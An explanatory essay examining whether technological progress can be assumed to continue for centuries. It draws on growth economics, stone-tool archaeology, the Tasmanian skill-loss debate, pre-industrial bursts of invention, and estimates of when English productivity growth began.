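# Can technological progress be assumed to continue for the next few centuries?

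## The argument that the last 500 years are a poor guide

Technological progress is growth in what people know how to make and do. For most of the time that humans and their ancestors have used tools, it was so slow that people died with the same techniques they had grown up with. It has been fast for at most 500 years, and only in the last two centuries have incomes in the leading economies risen steadily along with it. Anyone who forecasts the next few centuries has to decide how much weight to put on that recent stretch. In a steady-progress forecast, the growth rates of the last two centuries simply carry on, with no long halt and no singularity. (A singularity is growth that speeds up far beyond any past rate, usually because machines take over research.)

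The case against taking such a forecast for granted runs as follows:

1. Forecasts of the next few centuries usually extend recent progress.
2. The period they extend is a tiny and unusual part of the history of tool use.
3. An unusual period is weak evidence about what comes after it.
4. So a forecast of continued progress needs an argument of its own, beyond the fact that progress has continued lately.

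The economist Robert Gordon came close to this argument in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012). He disputed the belief, "nearly universal" among economists since Robert Solow's work on growth theory in the 1950s, that growth is a continuous process that will persist forever. There was almost no growth before 1750, he argued, so future growth is not guaranteed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar complaint in *This Can't Go On* (2021). He wrote that almost all news and analysis takes for granted a world that grows a few percent a year, which he calls "Business As Usual". Both men were arguing against the habit they describe, and neither offers a count of forecasts, so their claims only modestly support the first premise.

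### How small and how unusual the period is

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, which is a minimum age for toolmaking. Two animal bones from Ethiopia with what look like cut marks may push the date back to 3.4 million years, according to Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), and *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* treats still earlier flaked tools as likely. Toolmaking also seems to have been continuous from its start. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined the four largest gaps in the dated African sites and found none long enough, given the usual spacing of sites, to suggest that toolmakers had lost the craft between 3.3 and 1.5 million years ago.

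Two later starting points are also reasonable. Fossil evidence puts *Homo sapiens* in Africa more than 300,000 years ago, as Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026) note in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, at the start of the present warm epoch, a date that *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* also gives. The shares are simple divisions:

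| Starting point | Years ago | Share filled by the last 500 years | Share filled by the last 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools | 3,300,000 | 0.015% | 0.006% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 4% | 1.7% |

If the whole history of stone tools were a single day, the last 500 years would be its last 13 seconds.

The period is short, and progress during it was unusually fast. On Our World in Data's timeline, some 2.4 million years separate the first stone tools from the control of fire. Farming, writing and the wheel came several thousand years apart, but only 66 years passed between the first aeroplane flight and the first Moon landing. As a cruder measure, Karnofsky cites the page counts in Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which begins in 4 million BC. The years after 1500 take up 553 of its 654 pages, or 85%. He concedes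 that reference works may favour the recent past. They surely do, since we know far more about modern chemists than about the people who improved the hand axe, but only an enormous bias could produce that share if discoveries had been spread evenly over time.

The second premise therefore holds for all three starting points, though its force varies a good deal. Fast progress fills a share of the past about 275 times larger when the count starts with farming than when it starts with stone tools. The smallest figure, 0.015%, is probably the least relevant, because much of those 3.3 million years belongs to other species, among them *Paranthropus* and perhaps *Australopithecus*, with smaller brains and very small populations. Their slow progress is poor evidence about what a literate society of billions will do. None of these percentages is the probability that fast progress will continue.

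### Growth rates, doubling times and the two kinds of curve

A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year, and the doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time, which is 35 years at 2%, 47 years at 1.5%, and 700 years at 0.1%.

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant. An economy of size 100 that grows at 2% a year reaches 200 after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate rises with the size of the thing growing. In the simplest case, the rate is proportional to the size, so an economy that grows at 1% a year at size 100 will grow at 2% at size 200 and 4% at size 400. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. The doubling times add up to 100 years, so the size reaches infinity in year 100.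 Exponential growth follows the equation dY/dt = gY, where Y is output and g is the constant rate. This hyperbolic case follows dY/dt = aY², where a is a constant. Its solution is Y = Y₀/(1 − aY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output, and the denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(aY₀). Mathematicians call that date a singularity too. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so growth must stop following the formula before then.

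Small differences in the growth rate have large effects over centuries. If income per person grows at 1.5% a year for 300 years, it rises 87-fold; at 2%, it rises 380-fold. At 0.2%, the rate American growth falls to by 2100 in Gordon's most pessimistic scenario, it does not quite double. A forecast of steady progress is therefore a strong claim about the world of 2300, even if the annual rate sounds modest.

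Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. It equals population multiplied by average income, so growth in either can raise it. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists use it as a stand-in for the level of technology. If a country's labour and capital both grow by 50% while its output doubles, its TFP rises by a third, because 2 divided by 1.5 is about 1.33.

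### Technology is not the same as output

A society can increase its output with little new technology, by adding workers and machines or by copying techniques that others already have. Karnofsky uses 2%, his guess for growth in the most developed economies, rather than the higher world figure, because the latter includes poorer countries catching up.

Before the Industrial Revolution, new technology usually came with hardly any growth in income. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), written to explain that year's Nobel prize in economics, tracks income per person in England and Sweden from 1300 to 1700. The printing press and Newton's laws of motion both date from this period, yet income fluctuated and barely grew overall. From the early nineteenth century, the two countries grew at about 1.5% a year. Flat incomes therefore don't prove that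 invention had stopped, and "the unusual period" began about 1500 if measured by discoveries but closer to 1800 if measured by income.

Much of the benefit of earlier inventions went into supporting more people. This is Thomas Malthus's reasoning. Suppose a valley feeds 1,000 people at a bare living, and a better plough raises the harvest by a fifth. For a while everyone eats better, so more children survive, and the population grows until 1,200 people share the same land and live about as poorly as before. Because better technology leads to a larger population but no lasting rise in income per person, scholars use population as a proxy for technology before about 1500. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of world population since one million BC on that assumption and a second one, that a larger population produces more new ideas. Ashraf and Galor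 (2011) tested the Malthusian part on data up to 1500 and found that better technology went with denser population, while its effect on income per person was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Population is an imperfect proxy for technology. A plague can halve a population without reducing its technical knowledge. Population estimates are also partly guesswork. Collins, in *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology*, points out that a standard source, the historical population atlas by McEvedy and Jones, let the presumed level of a region's culture influence its population estimates. Inferring the level of technology from those estimates is therefore partly circular. GWP estimates have a related problem. Hanson (2000) explains that the economic historian Brad De Long filled the long gap in the world product record by inferring income from population growth, using a relation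 that seemed to hold between roughly 1850 and 1950. A GWP figure for the year 1000 therefore depends largely on population estimates.

### Four futures, and why the argument does not choose among them

If recent progress can't simply be extended, four broad possibilities remain: steady progress, stagnation, acceleration and collapse. In stagnation, technological growth falls to around zero and stays there for a century or more, without a disaster. In acceleration, growth speeds up well beyond today's rate, perhaps as far as a singularity. In a collapse, a catastrophe leaves people unable to do much of what they can do now. These possibilities can also follow one another, as when a burst of acceleration runs into physical limits and ends in stagnation.

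An unusual period of progress need not end soon, though Gordon leans towards thinking this one will. He suggests that the progress of the last 250 years may prove "a unique episode in human history". By his measure, growth in the leading economy peaked in the middle of the twentieth century and has slowed since. American incomes doubled in the 28 years from 1929 and in the 31 years from 1957, but in his sketch the next doubling, from 2007, takes almost a century. Gordon calls the exercise deliberately provocative, and he chose some of its numbers so that growth would fall to the English rate of 1300 to 1700. The sketch therefore illustrates a return to slow growth but is not evidence that one is coming. The Breakthrough Institute's *Is Economic Growth Coming to an End?* dismissed the method as simplistic curve fitting and held that growth has been robust for centuries, though it granted that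 continued growth is not guaranteed.

Karnofsky draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. He argues that growth has been accelerating for thousands of years, so an explosion in growth would be "right on trend". He also argues that physical limits rule out sustaining today's growth rate over the very long run. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports the pattern behind this reading. In De Long's series, growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the world economy, which is the hyperbolic case above.

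One economist takes the oddness of the present as a reason to expect less growth, while Karnofsky takes it as a reason to expect either much more growth or an end to it. We can't tell from this oddness alone which of the four futures is most likely, because all four share the same past. People who expect collapse and people who expect steady progress agree that the last 500 years were unlike the 300,000 before them. If every hypothesis fits a piece of evidence equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged.

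The start of farming is a useful test of the third premise. Five hundred years after people first planted crops, farming too had filled only about 0.17% of the history of *Homo sapiens*, and a cautious observer might have bet on a general return to foraging. Farming has now lasted some 11,500 years more. But many other early periods of invention and rising income faded, so an observer can't tell whether an unusual period will last from how brief it has been so far. It would help to know what caused the growth and whether that cause is likely to last. The fourth premise therefore applies to forecasts of stagnation as well as growth. A forecaster who predicts stagnation because it was the rule for so long is also extending a past period, only a longer one.

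People have raised the question for different reasons. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked it in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He still thought a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but he sketched several futures without one, in which plans for more than fifty years ahead would start to matter. He remarked of human survival that we have "essentially one experiment to observe", and the same is true of growth. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asked whether growth over the next several centuries would stay steady, radically increase or decline toward zero, because the answer matters for problems from climate change to war between great powers. He mainly examined the claim that economic history follows a hyperbola, and found little support for it.

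The most prominent statement of this argument came from the committee for the 2025 economics prize, awarded to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for work on growth through innovation. The Academy's account ends with the lesson that "sustained growth cannot be taken for granted", since stagnation has been the norm for most of human history. It lists four threats: a few companies dominating their markets, restrictions on academic freedom, knowledge expanding within regions instead of worldwide, and groups blocking new technology because they stand to lose from it. In the press release, *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025), the committee's chair, John Hassler, called for upholding the mechanisms behind innovation "so that we do not fall back into stagnation".

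The committee warned that growth may stop if societies let the conditions for it decay. It attached no date or probability to this, and the same account describes growth since the Industrial Revolution as remarkably stable. Gordon's worry is harder to act on, because he thinks many of the greatest inventions could happen only once. If he is right, growth would slow even in a country that kept its markets open and its universities free.

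## How often technology advanced, stood still or was lost before 1500

Gordon and the prize committee both relied on incomes to conclude that the past had almost no growth. Techniques also left physical evidence, and for more than 99% of the history of tool use, nearly all of that evidence is stone.

### The stone-tool record

In the Oldowan, the earliest widespread kind of toolmaking, people struck one stone with another to knock off sharp-edged flakes. Key and colleagues estimate that it lasted 1.6 to 2.0 million years. The Acheulean, known for hand axes flaked on both faces, began about 1.8 million years ago and survived in some regions until roughly 200,000 years ago. Each therefore lasted at least five times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

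Toolmaking skill did not improve steadily during that time. Toolmakers at Lokalalei 2C in Kenya were already flaking stone with great control 2.3 million years ago. The 2.56-million-year-old tools from OGS-7 in Ethiopia are about as complex as others made some 900,000 years later.

In cumulative culture, people build on what earlier generations learned. To find out when this began, Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for the point at which tools became too complicated for one person to invent alone. They divided each toolmaking method into separate actions, which Paige compared in Scientific American to the steps of a recipe. A 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia took three steps to make.

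The researchers also needed a baseline, the number of steps toolmakers can reach without cumulative culture. They based it on the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, experiments in which untrained people worked flint, and others in which stone was flaked at random. The baseline ran from one to six steps. The table combines the counts in Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) with those in ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years*, which also gives the sample size of 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites.

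| Period | Steps needed to make a tool |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Scientific American reports a slightly higher maximum of 19 steps, for a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault conclude that people relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. By their figures, more than 80% of the history of stone tools had passed before anyone made a tool that a beginner clearly could not have made unaided.

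The true date could be earlier, because people who made simple stone tools didn't necessarily have a simple culture. The lower end of the range rose only from four steps to five, so people kept making easy tools alongside the hard ones. Other evidence points to the same period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the first cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, because modern volunteers find it very hard to learn to make late Acheulean tools just by watching. The first stone blades fixed to handles also date from this period.

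Counting steps is only one way to measure complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts the levels of nested sub-tasks, and finds four for an Oldowan flake and six for a late Acheulean one. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* also found deeper nesting in Acheulean toolmaking, but more separate rules per sequence in Oldowan toolmaking. Which of two industries ranks as more complex can therefore depend on the measure, although a rise from seven steps to 18 is too large to be explained by how steps are defined.

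### Skills lost in Tasmania

Long pauses in technology are easier to detect in the archaeological record than losses. The most disputed case of loss is Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea covered the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Their descendants then had no outside contact for about ten thousand years.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gathered the evidence that Aboriginal Tasmanians lost valuable skills over thousands of years. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 seven thousand years ago and by 15 to 1 four thousand years ago. Bone tools then disappear about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear across the island about 3,800 years ago, although fish had probably supplied a fifth of the meat people ate. Some of the bone tools were probably used to sew warm clothes,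 but the Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore wallaby skins slung over the shoulder. Their toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. Henrich grants that the Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing items.

His explanation is a model of learning. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. A larger group has more chances of producing such a learner. The average change in skill per generation is

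Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people who learn from one another, α is the amount by which a typical copy falls short, and β is how widely the copies vary. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

For example, if β is 1 and a difficult skill has an α of 8, average skill rises by 0.87 per generation in a group of 4,000 learners but falls by 0.52 in a group of 1,000. The break-even size is about 1,670. For an easier skill with an α of 6, it is only about 230, so the same fall in numbers merely slows the improvement. The model therefore predicts that an isolated population will lose its hardest techniques and keep, or even improve, its simple ones. Henrich points out that Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools vanished. From an estimated population of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, he puts the number of learners for a typical skill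 at about 800.

There are objections to two other explanations for the Tasmanians' losses. Some archaeologists had argued that the Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothes because neither was worth the effort in their climate. Henrich points out that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar or colder climate and used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. The Fuegian population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanian one and kept in touch with groups to the north. The second explanation is chance, since a small population could lose a technique if the few people who knew it had no pupils. But chance should eliminate simple skills as often as complex ones, and over thousands of years someone should have reinvented the useful ones.

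The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that some small populations maintain highly complex technologies, according to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) disputed the Tasmanian evidence in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They wrote that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. After giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and mined ochre, all of which are harder. (Henrich had described the canoes as crude rafts.) If people drop an easy skill and keep harder ones, that is the opposite of what the model predicts.

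Vaesen and colleagues also disputed the model's assumptions. In small societies, children mostly learn from their parents. When the researchers simulated learning only from a parent, population size made no difference. People can also make up for a missing expert by practising more, or put up with a poorer catch instead of abandoning their nets. The researchers also listed eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible influence on the complexity of tools or culture. Only two supported the population theory, while four found a link only with environmental risk.

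Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Change becomes slower, but the break-even population stays the same. The effect of population disappears only when p is exactly zero, and then skill never improves in a group of any size. They also cite field studies in which children learn first from their parents and later from experts. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, for example, young men learn from great elephant hunters. On coping with a poorer tool, they argue that forgetting how to make a bowstring leaves someone with a useless bow rather than a slightly worse one.

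The reply is less persuasive on the comparative studies. Henrich and colleagues argue that census figures are the wrong measure, because the theory concerns everyone who shares information, including people in neighbouring groups. The distinction is reasonable, and *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* supports it with a simulation of central African foragers, in which scattered camps kept complex techniques through bad periods as long as they picked up ideas from distant camps at least as fast as they lost them. But if nobody measures contact between groups, almost any unfavourable result can be explained away by appealing to it. The best comparative support comes from a study co-written by Mark Collard, one of the model's critics. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues,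 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups.

In their reply, Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. The Tasmanian case is therefore weaker than its reputation. The Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and probably stopped fishing, but a general decline in their technology is unproven.

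Better examples of loss come from elsewhere. Henrich cites the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who described in 1912 how the people of the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, could no longer build the seagoing canoes in which their ancestors must have arrived. They had only bamboo rafts too flimsy to leave the island group. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands also lost canoe-building but had partly recovered it by the mid-nineteenth century. *The cultural niche* (2011), by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, describes how the Inuit of north-west Greenland lost the kayak and the bow after an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make them. They had neither for about forty years, until migrants from Baffin Island taught them again. The losses in the Banks Islands and Greenland were both local, and in the Greenland case people elsewhere still had the skills.

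### Experiments on group size

Several teams have tested in the laboratory whether group size affects how well people keep and improve technology. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Derex, Beugin and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a fishing net, which was more complicated but earned more. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved the tools more often and were more likely to keep making both. Henrich and colleagues report that small groups often fell back on the arrowhead and permanently lost the ability to make the net.

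Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, in *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), varied the number of teachers instead. In one experiment, which ran for ten "generations", each participant learned to use image-editing software from either one or five members of the previous generation. Skill rose steadily across generations with five teachers but did not improve with one. A second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill fell in both conditions, but faster with one teacher than with five.

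Other experiments have found no benefit from larger groups. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distance improved over the generations only for those who saw one predecessor, and by about as much as when people practised alone. Those who saw more planes had better designs to copy but may have had too much to remember. An earlier experiment by Caldwell and Millen (2010) also found no benefit, which Henrich and colleagues attributed to the task being easy.

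These experiments show that copying errors can destroy a skill and that having more people to learn from can protect it, at least for some tasks. Applying them to a whole society requires a large extrapolation. In Henrich's equation, going from one teacher to five has the same effect as going from 800 learners to 4,000, because both multiply N by five. Laboratories have been able to test only the smaller change, so it is an assumption that the equation holds for thousands of people. Real societies also have years of apprenticeship, trade and sometimes writing. Specialists make the extrapolation harder still, since a society with full-time smiths has fewer people learning metalwork but gives each of them far more practice.

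### Bursts of invention that faded

Larger societies seldom forgot basic skills, but their periods of rapid improvement came to an end. In *Efflorescences and Economic Growth in World History* (2002), the sociologist Jack Goldstone called these temporary bursts of growth and invention in pre-industrial societies "efflorescences". He thought they were fairly common, and that the question to answer was why Britain's didn't fade.

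In the late Roman Republic and early Empire, builders developed concrete that set under water, glassblowing spread from the eastern Mediterranean, and millers made increasing use of water power. The Roman economy also left an unusually good physical record. Smelting silver from lead ore released lead into the air, and some of it settled on the Greenland ice sheet in yearly layers of snow. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) estimates emissions from the layers dating from 1100 BC to AD 800. Emissions peaked under the Roman Empire, dropped sharply with the Antonine plague, which began in AD 165, and stayed low for more than 500 years.

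Lead pollution reflects only mining and smelting, and a plague could close mines even if people still knew how to work them. Roman technique did decline later in some places. Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) describes how potters in Britain stopped using the wheel in the fifth century. The eastern Mediterranean, however, remained prosperous until about 600.

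The Abbasid caliphs founded Baghdad in 762. Within a century the city had paper mills, al-Khwarizmi had written the book that gave algebra its name, and the Banu Musa brothers had described about a hundred mechanical devices. Pamuk and Shatzmiller (2014), in *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East*, found that unskilled workers in Iraq and Egypt earned more than bare subsistence for most of the medieval period. They attribute these wages largely to earlier plagues, which had made labour scarce, so the wages don't prove that techniques had improved. But they argue that high wages contributed to the Islamic golden age by creating demand for better goods. Civil wars and army coups weakened the caliphate in the ninth century, irrigation decayed, and a dynasty from Iran took control of Baghdad in 945. Scholars and craftsmen continued their work in Cairo, Spain and central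 Asia.

Song China (960–1279) may have come closer to an industrial revolution than any other society before 1500. Its inventors produced movable type and a water-driven astronomical clock, its armies used gunpowder weapons, and its sailors steered by magnetic compass. The historian Robert Hartwell used tax returns to estimate that iron output per person rose sixfold between 806 and 1078, to a total of about 125,000 tons a year, though later historians have disputed the total. Invaders from Manchuria captured the capital and the north in 1127, and the Mongols completed the conquest of the south in 1279. The Chinese continued to use gunpowder, the compass and printing, but they lost the astronomical clock. The invaders from Manchuria carried it off, and the Song court in the south failed to build another.

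The Dutch Republic is a useful comparison from after 1500. From the 1580s, its people built wind-driven sawmills, cheap cargo ships that needed only small crews, the first telescopes and the first pendulum clock. *The First Modern Economy* (de Vries and van der Woude, 1997) puts the share of the province of Holland's people living in towns at about 45% in 1514 and about 60% in the 1670s. Growth then faltered under war, heavy taxes and foreign trade barriers. Progress levelled off, but the Dutch remained among the richest people in Europe and lost little of their technical knowledge.

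| Efflorescence | Approximate dates | Duration in years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire | 30 BC to AD 165 | 200 | Plague, then invasion and division |
| Abbasid Iraq | 762 to 861 or 945 | 100–180 | Civil war and decaying irrigation |
| Song China | 960 to 1127 or 1279 | 170–320 | Conquest |
| Dutch Republic | 1580s to 1670s | 90 | Plateau under war and taxes |

The dates mostly mark political events, because nobody can say in which year a society became less inventive. Starting the Roman burst in 200 BC, when mining was already expanding, would make it about 365 years long. On any reasonable dates, the bursts lasted from about one century to three or four, and the income growth that began in the early nineteenth century has so far lasted about as long. How much this similarity should affect a forecast depends on whether the modern burst is the same kind of burst.

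### Was stagnation the norm?

The past may look more static than it was, partly because sites are scarce. The four gaps that Key and colleagues tested in the Oldowan record are between 90,000 and 180,000 years long. Toolmakers could have invented and forgotten several techniques within one of these gaps without leaving a trace. Key and colleagues also concede that their result would look the same if toolmakers had routinely lost the craft and others had soon reinvented it.

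Another reason is that most materials decay. At Kalambo Falls in Zambia, waterlogged ground preserved two logs shaped to fit together at least 476,000 years ago. Almost all other woodwork of that age has rotted, along with any rope, baskets and leather. Metal survives better, but people melt it down. The only surviving example of the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator with dozens of bronze gears, came from a shipwreck. Without that wreck, historians would probably think that such complex gearing began with the clocks of medieval Europe, more than a thousand years later. The mechanism is therefore evidence of both an unrecorded advance and a serious loss.

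Inventions spread slowly. The Chinese made paper by about AD 100. Baghdad had paper mills in the late eighth century, Spain had them by the twelfth, and England only in the 1490s. A historian who studied only England would find no progress in writing materials for most of the Middle Ages and then a sudden change, though people elsewhere had been improving paper for well over a thousand years.

Even allowing for these biases, technology advanced slowly in the distant past. If Paige and Perreault had missed nine of every ten improvements, the pace would still have been too slow to notice within a lifetime. Population growth gives a rough check for the farming era. Kremer used estimates of about 4 million people worldwide in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500, which imply average growth of 0.04% a year. If better techniques made most of that increase possible, as Malthus's reasoning suggests,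 then the capacity to feed people doubled about every 1,700 years, or grew by about 2.5% in sixty years. Halving or doubling the estimate for 10,000 BC changes the growth rate very little.

"Stagnation was the norm" is thus a fair description of a typical century before 1500, but it is misleading about the whole period, because growth that was near zero by modern standards still added up to farming, cities, writing and steel. *Complexity and technological evolution* cautions against the opposite mistake of assuming that technology always becomes more complex, since much of the evidence usually given for this shows only that new devices descend from old ones.

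No decline before 1500 seems to have set technology back everywhere. After palace society in Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries, but Egyptians and Chinese kept writing. While western Europe was losing Roman techniques, the eastern empire and Persia kept theirs, and China soon entered one of its most prosperous periods. World population growth did pause, since on Kremer's figures there were about 190 million people in both AD 200 and AD 400. The fourteenth century came closest to a general decline, because the Black Death struck much of Eurasia and North Africa and world population fell slightly between 1300 and 1400. Even then, Europeans were building their first public clocks and cannon.

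Technology lost in one place often survived elsewhere, partly because societies were separate. A war in Iraq could not stop ironworkers in China, and no disaster in Eurasia reached the Americas before 1492. Lost skills could return from places where people had kept them, as the kayak returned to Greenland. Today many more people and libraries hold copies of human knowledge, so it is less likely to be forgotten. But economies also depend on one another far more, so a breakdown might leave fewer places unaffected.

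## When sustained growth began and how steady it has been

The date when the modern burst of progress began determines whether it has already outlasted the earlier ones. The date also matters for forecasts, because a growth rate averaged over the wrong period will be too high or too low.

### Reconstructing wages, output and productivity

No government published regular national income statistics before the twentieth century, so economic historians work from documents written for other purposes. Colleges, churches and towns recorded what they paid their builders. Historians divide a builder's daily pay by the prices of food, fuel and cloth to get his real wage, which is how much a day's pay could buy. English parish registers of baptisms and burials allow good population estimates from about 1540, but before then historians have only scattered records from manors and villages. They estimate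 total output by adding up what farms, workshops and services produced, as Stephen Broadberry and colleagues did for Britain back to 1270.

TFP is the hardest of these to estimate. The economic historian Gregory Clark did it by averaging the changes in English real wages, rents and the return on capital, instead of comparing output with inputs in the usual way. He reasoned that if a country gets more out of the same inputs, somebody's income must rise.

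The results can differ widely. Clark's series implies that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century, when it had railways, than in the fifteenth. Robert Allen's estimates for farming alone show a rise of 162% between 1500 and 1850. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) puts the rise for the whole economy at 95%. A single error in the version Clark published in 2010 made productivity appear to fall by about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s. He corrected it in 2016, but the revised series still shows no long-run gain. Clark commented that the swings in his series implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the economy unless they were measurement error.

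### When productivity growth began in England

Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity because they also depend on how many people share the land, so they can change without new technology. The Black Death and later plagues halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. They fell again as the population recovered.

Bouscasse and colleagues separate the two influences with an equation for the wage that employers will pay:

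w = φ + a − αl

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, a is the logarithm of productivity, l is the logarithm of the number of workers, and φ is a constant. The number α measures how strongly wages fall as the number of workers rises. To estimate it, the researchers compared wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death caused nearly all the change between them. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their old level. They estimated α to be 0.70.

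At that value, doubling the workforce cuts wages by 38% if productivity doesn't change. If the workforce doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 62%. The researchers applied this reasoning to every decade from 1250 to 1860. England had almost exactly the same population and real wage in 1630 as in 1300, so productivity could hardly have changed between those dates. After 1630, population and wages rose together.

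The estimated growth rates depend on what else the model includes. The table gives each model's estimate of productivity growth per decade, with the 95% probability range in brackets.

| Model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and population only | 0% (−1 to 2) | 4% (2 to 10) | 19% (17 to 22) |
| Capital added | 0% (−1 to 1) | 3% (1 to 5) | 16% (11 to 20) |
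| Capital added, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% (−1 to 1) | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

The researchers prefer the last row. Before steam power, getting more energy required more land to grow wood for fuel and fodder for horses. Coal removed that constraint. In the model, a 1% increase in land raised output by 0.54% before 1760 but by only 0.29% by 1860. Much of the apparent surge in productivity in the upper rows is therefore counted in the last row as an escape from the shortage of land. Bouscasse and colleagues say that either description is legitimate, but a country can escape its dependence on land only once, so the 19% and 16% figures would be poor rates to project forward.

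The simplest model and the fuller ones all give 1600 as the most likely date for the start of growth, but the date is uncertain. In the simplest model, the probability that growth had begun before 1640 is 59%, rising to 73% for 1680. "Zero" growth before 1600 means growth too slow to detect. Kremer's world population figures imply productivity growth of 0.4% per decade between 1200 and 1500, which falls within the model's range.

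Historians also disagree about how many days people worked. One set of estimates shows a sharp drop after the Black Death and a long rise in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, while another shows only modest changes. When Bouscasse and colleagues used the first set, they still found that growth began around 1600, but their estimates of the later growth rates rose to 3% and 6% per decade. The study also assumes that employers paid workers what their labour added to output. If landlords and employers gradually lost the power to hold wages down, the change would wrongly appear as higher productivity. The researchers expect this bias to be small because such a change would have been slow.

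The model also helps explain why earlier bursts could last so long. A doubling of income raised English population growth by only three to six percentage points per decade, and recovering half of the population lost to a plague took more than a century. Wages could therefore stay high for generations after productivity had stopped rising. Two centuries of prosperity did not prove that a pre-industrial society had escaped Malthusian limits, though the evidence for modern Britain is stronger because land now matters much less.

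England was also not the first country to speed up. Dutch TFP grew by 0.64% a year between 1540 and 1620, faster than in Britain at any time in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, according to *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2025). It then fell sharply until 1665 and barely grew afterwards, so the Dutch made no lasting gain between 1540 and 1800, even though in 1620 there was better reason to expect sustained growth in Amsterdam than in London.

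### Fewer bad years, not better good years

The Dutch reversal is an extreme case of what Broadberry and Wallis call "shrinking", a fall in output per person. They split an economy's average growth into two parts. The contribution of growing is the share of years in which output per person rose, multiplied by the average growth in those years. The contribution of shrinking is the same calculation for the years in which it fell.

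Between 1700 and 1750, British output per person grew in 52% of years, by an average of 2.85%, and shrank in the other 48%, by an average of 2.78%. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall growth was only 0.15% a year. Between 1750 and 1800, overall growth rose to 0.43% a year, even though the average increase in years of growth fell to 2.47%. All of the improvement in these first decades of the Industrial Revolution came from contractions becoming slightly rarer and milder, with an average fall of 1.98%.

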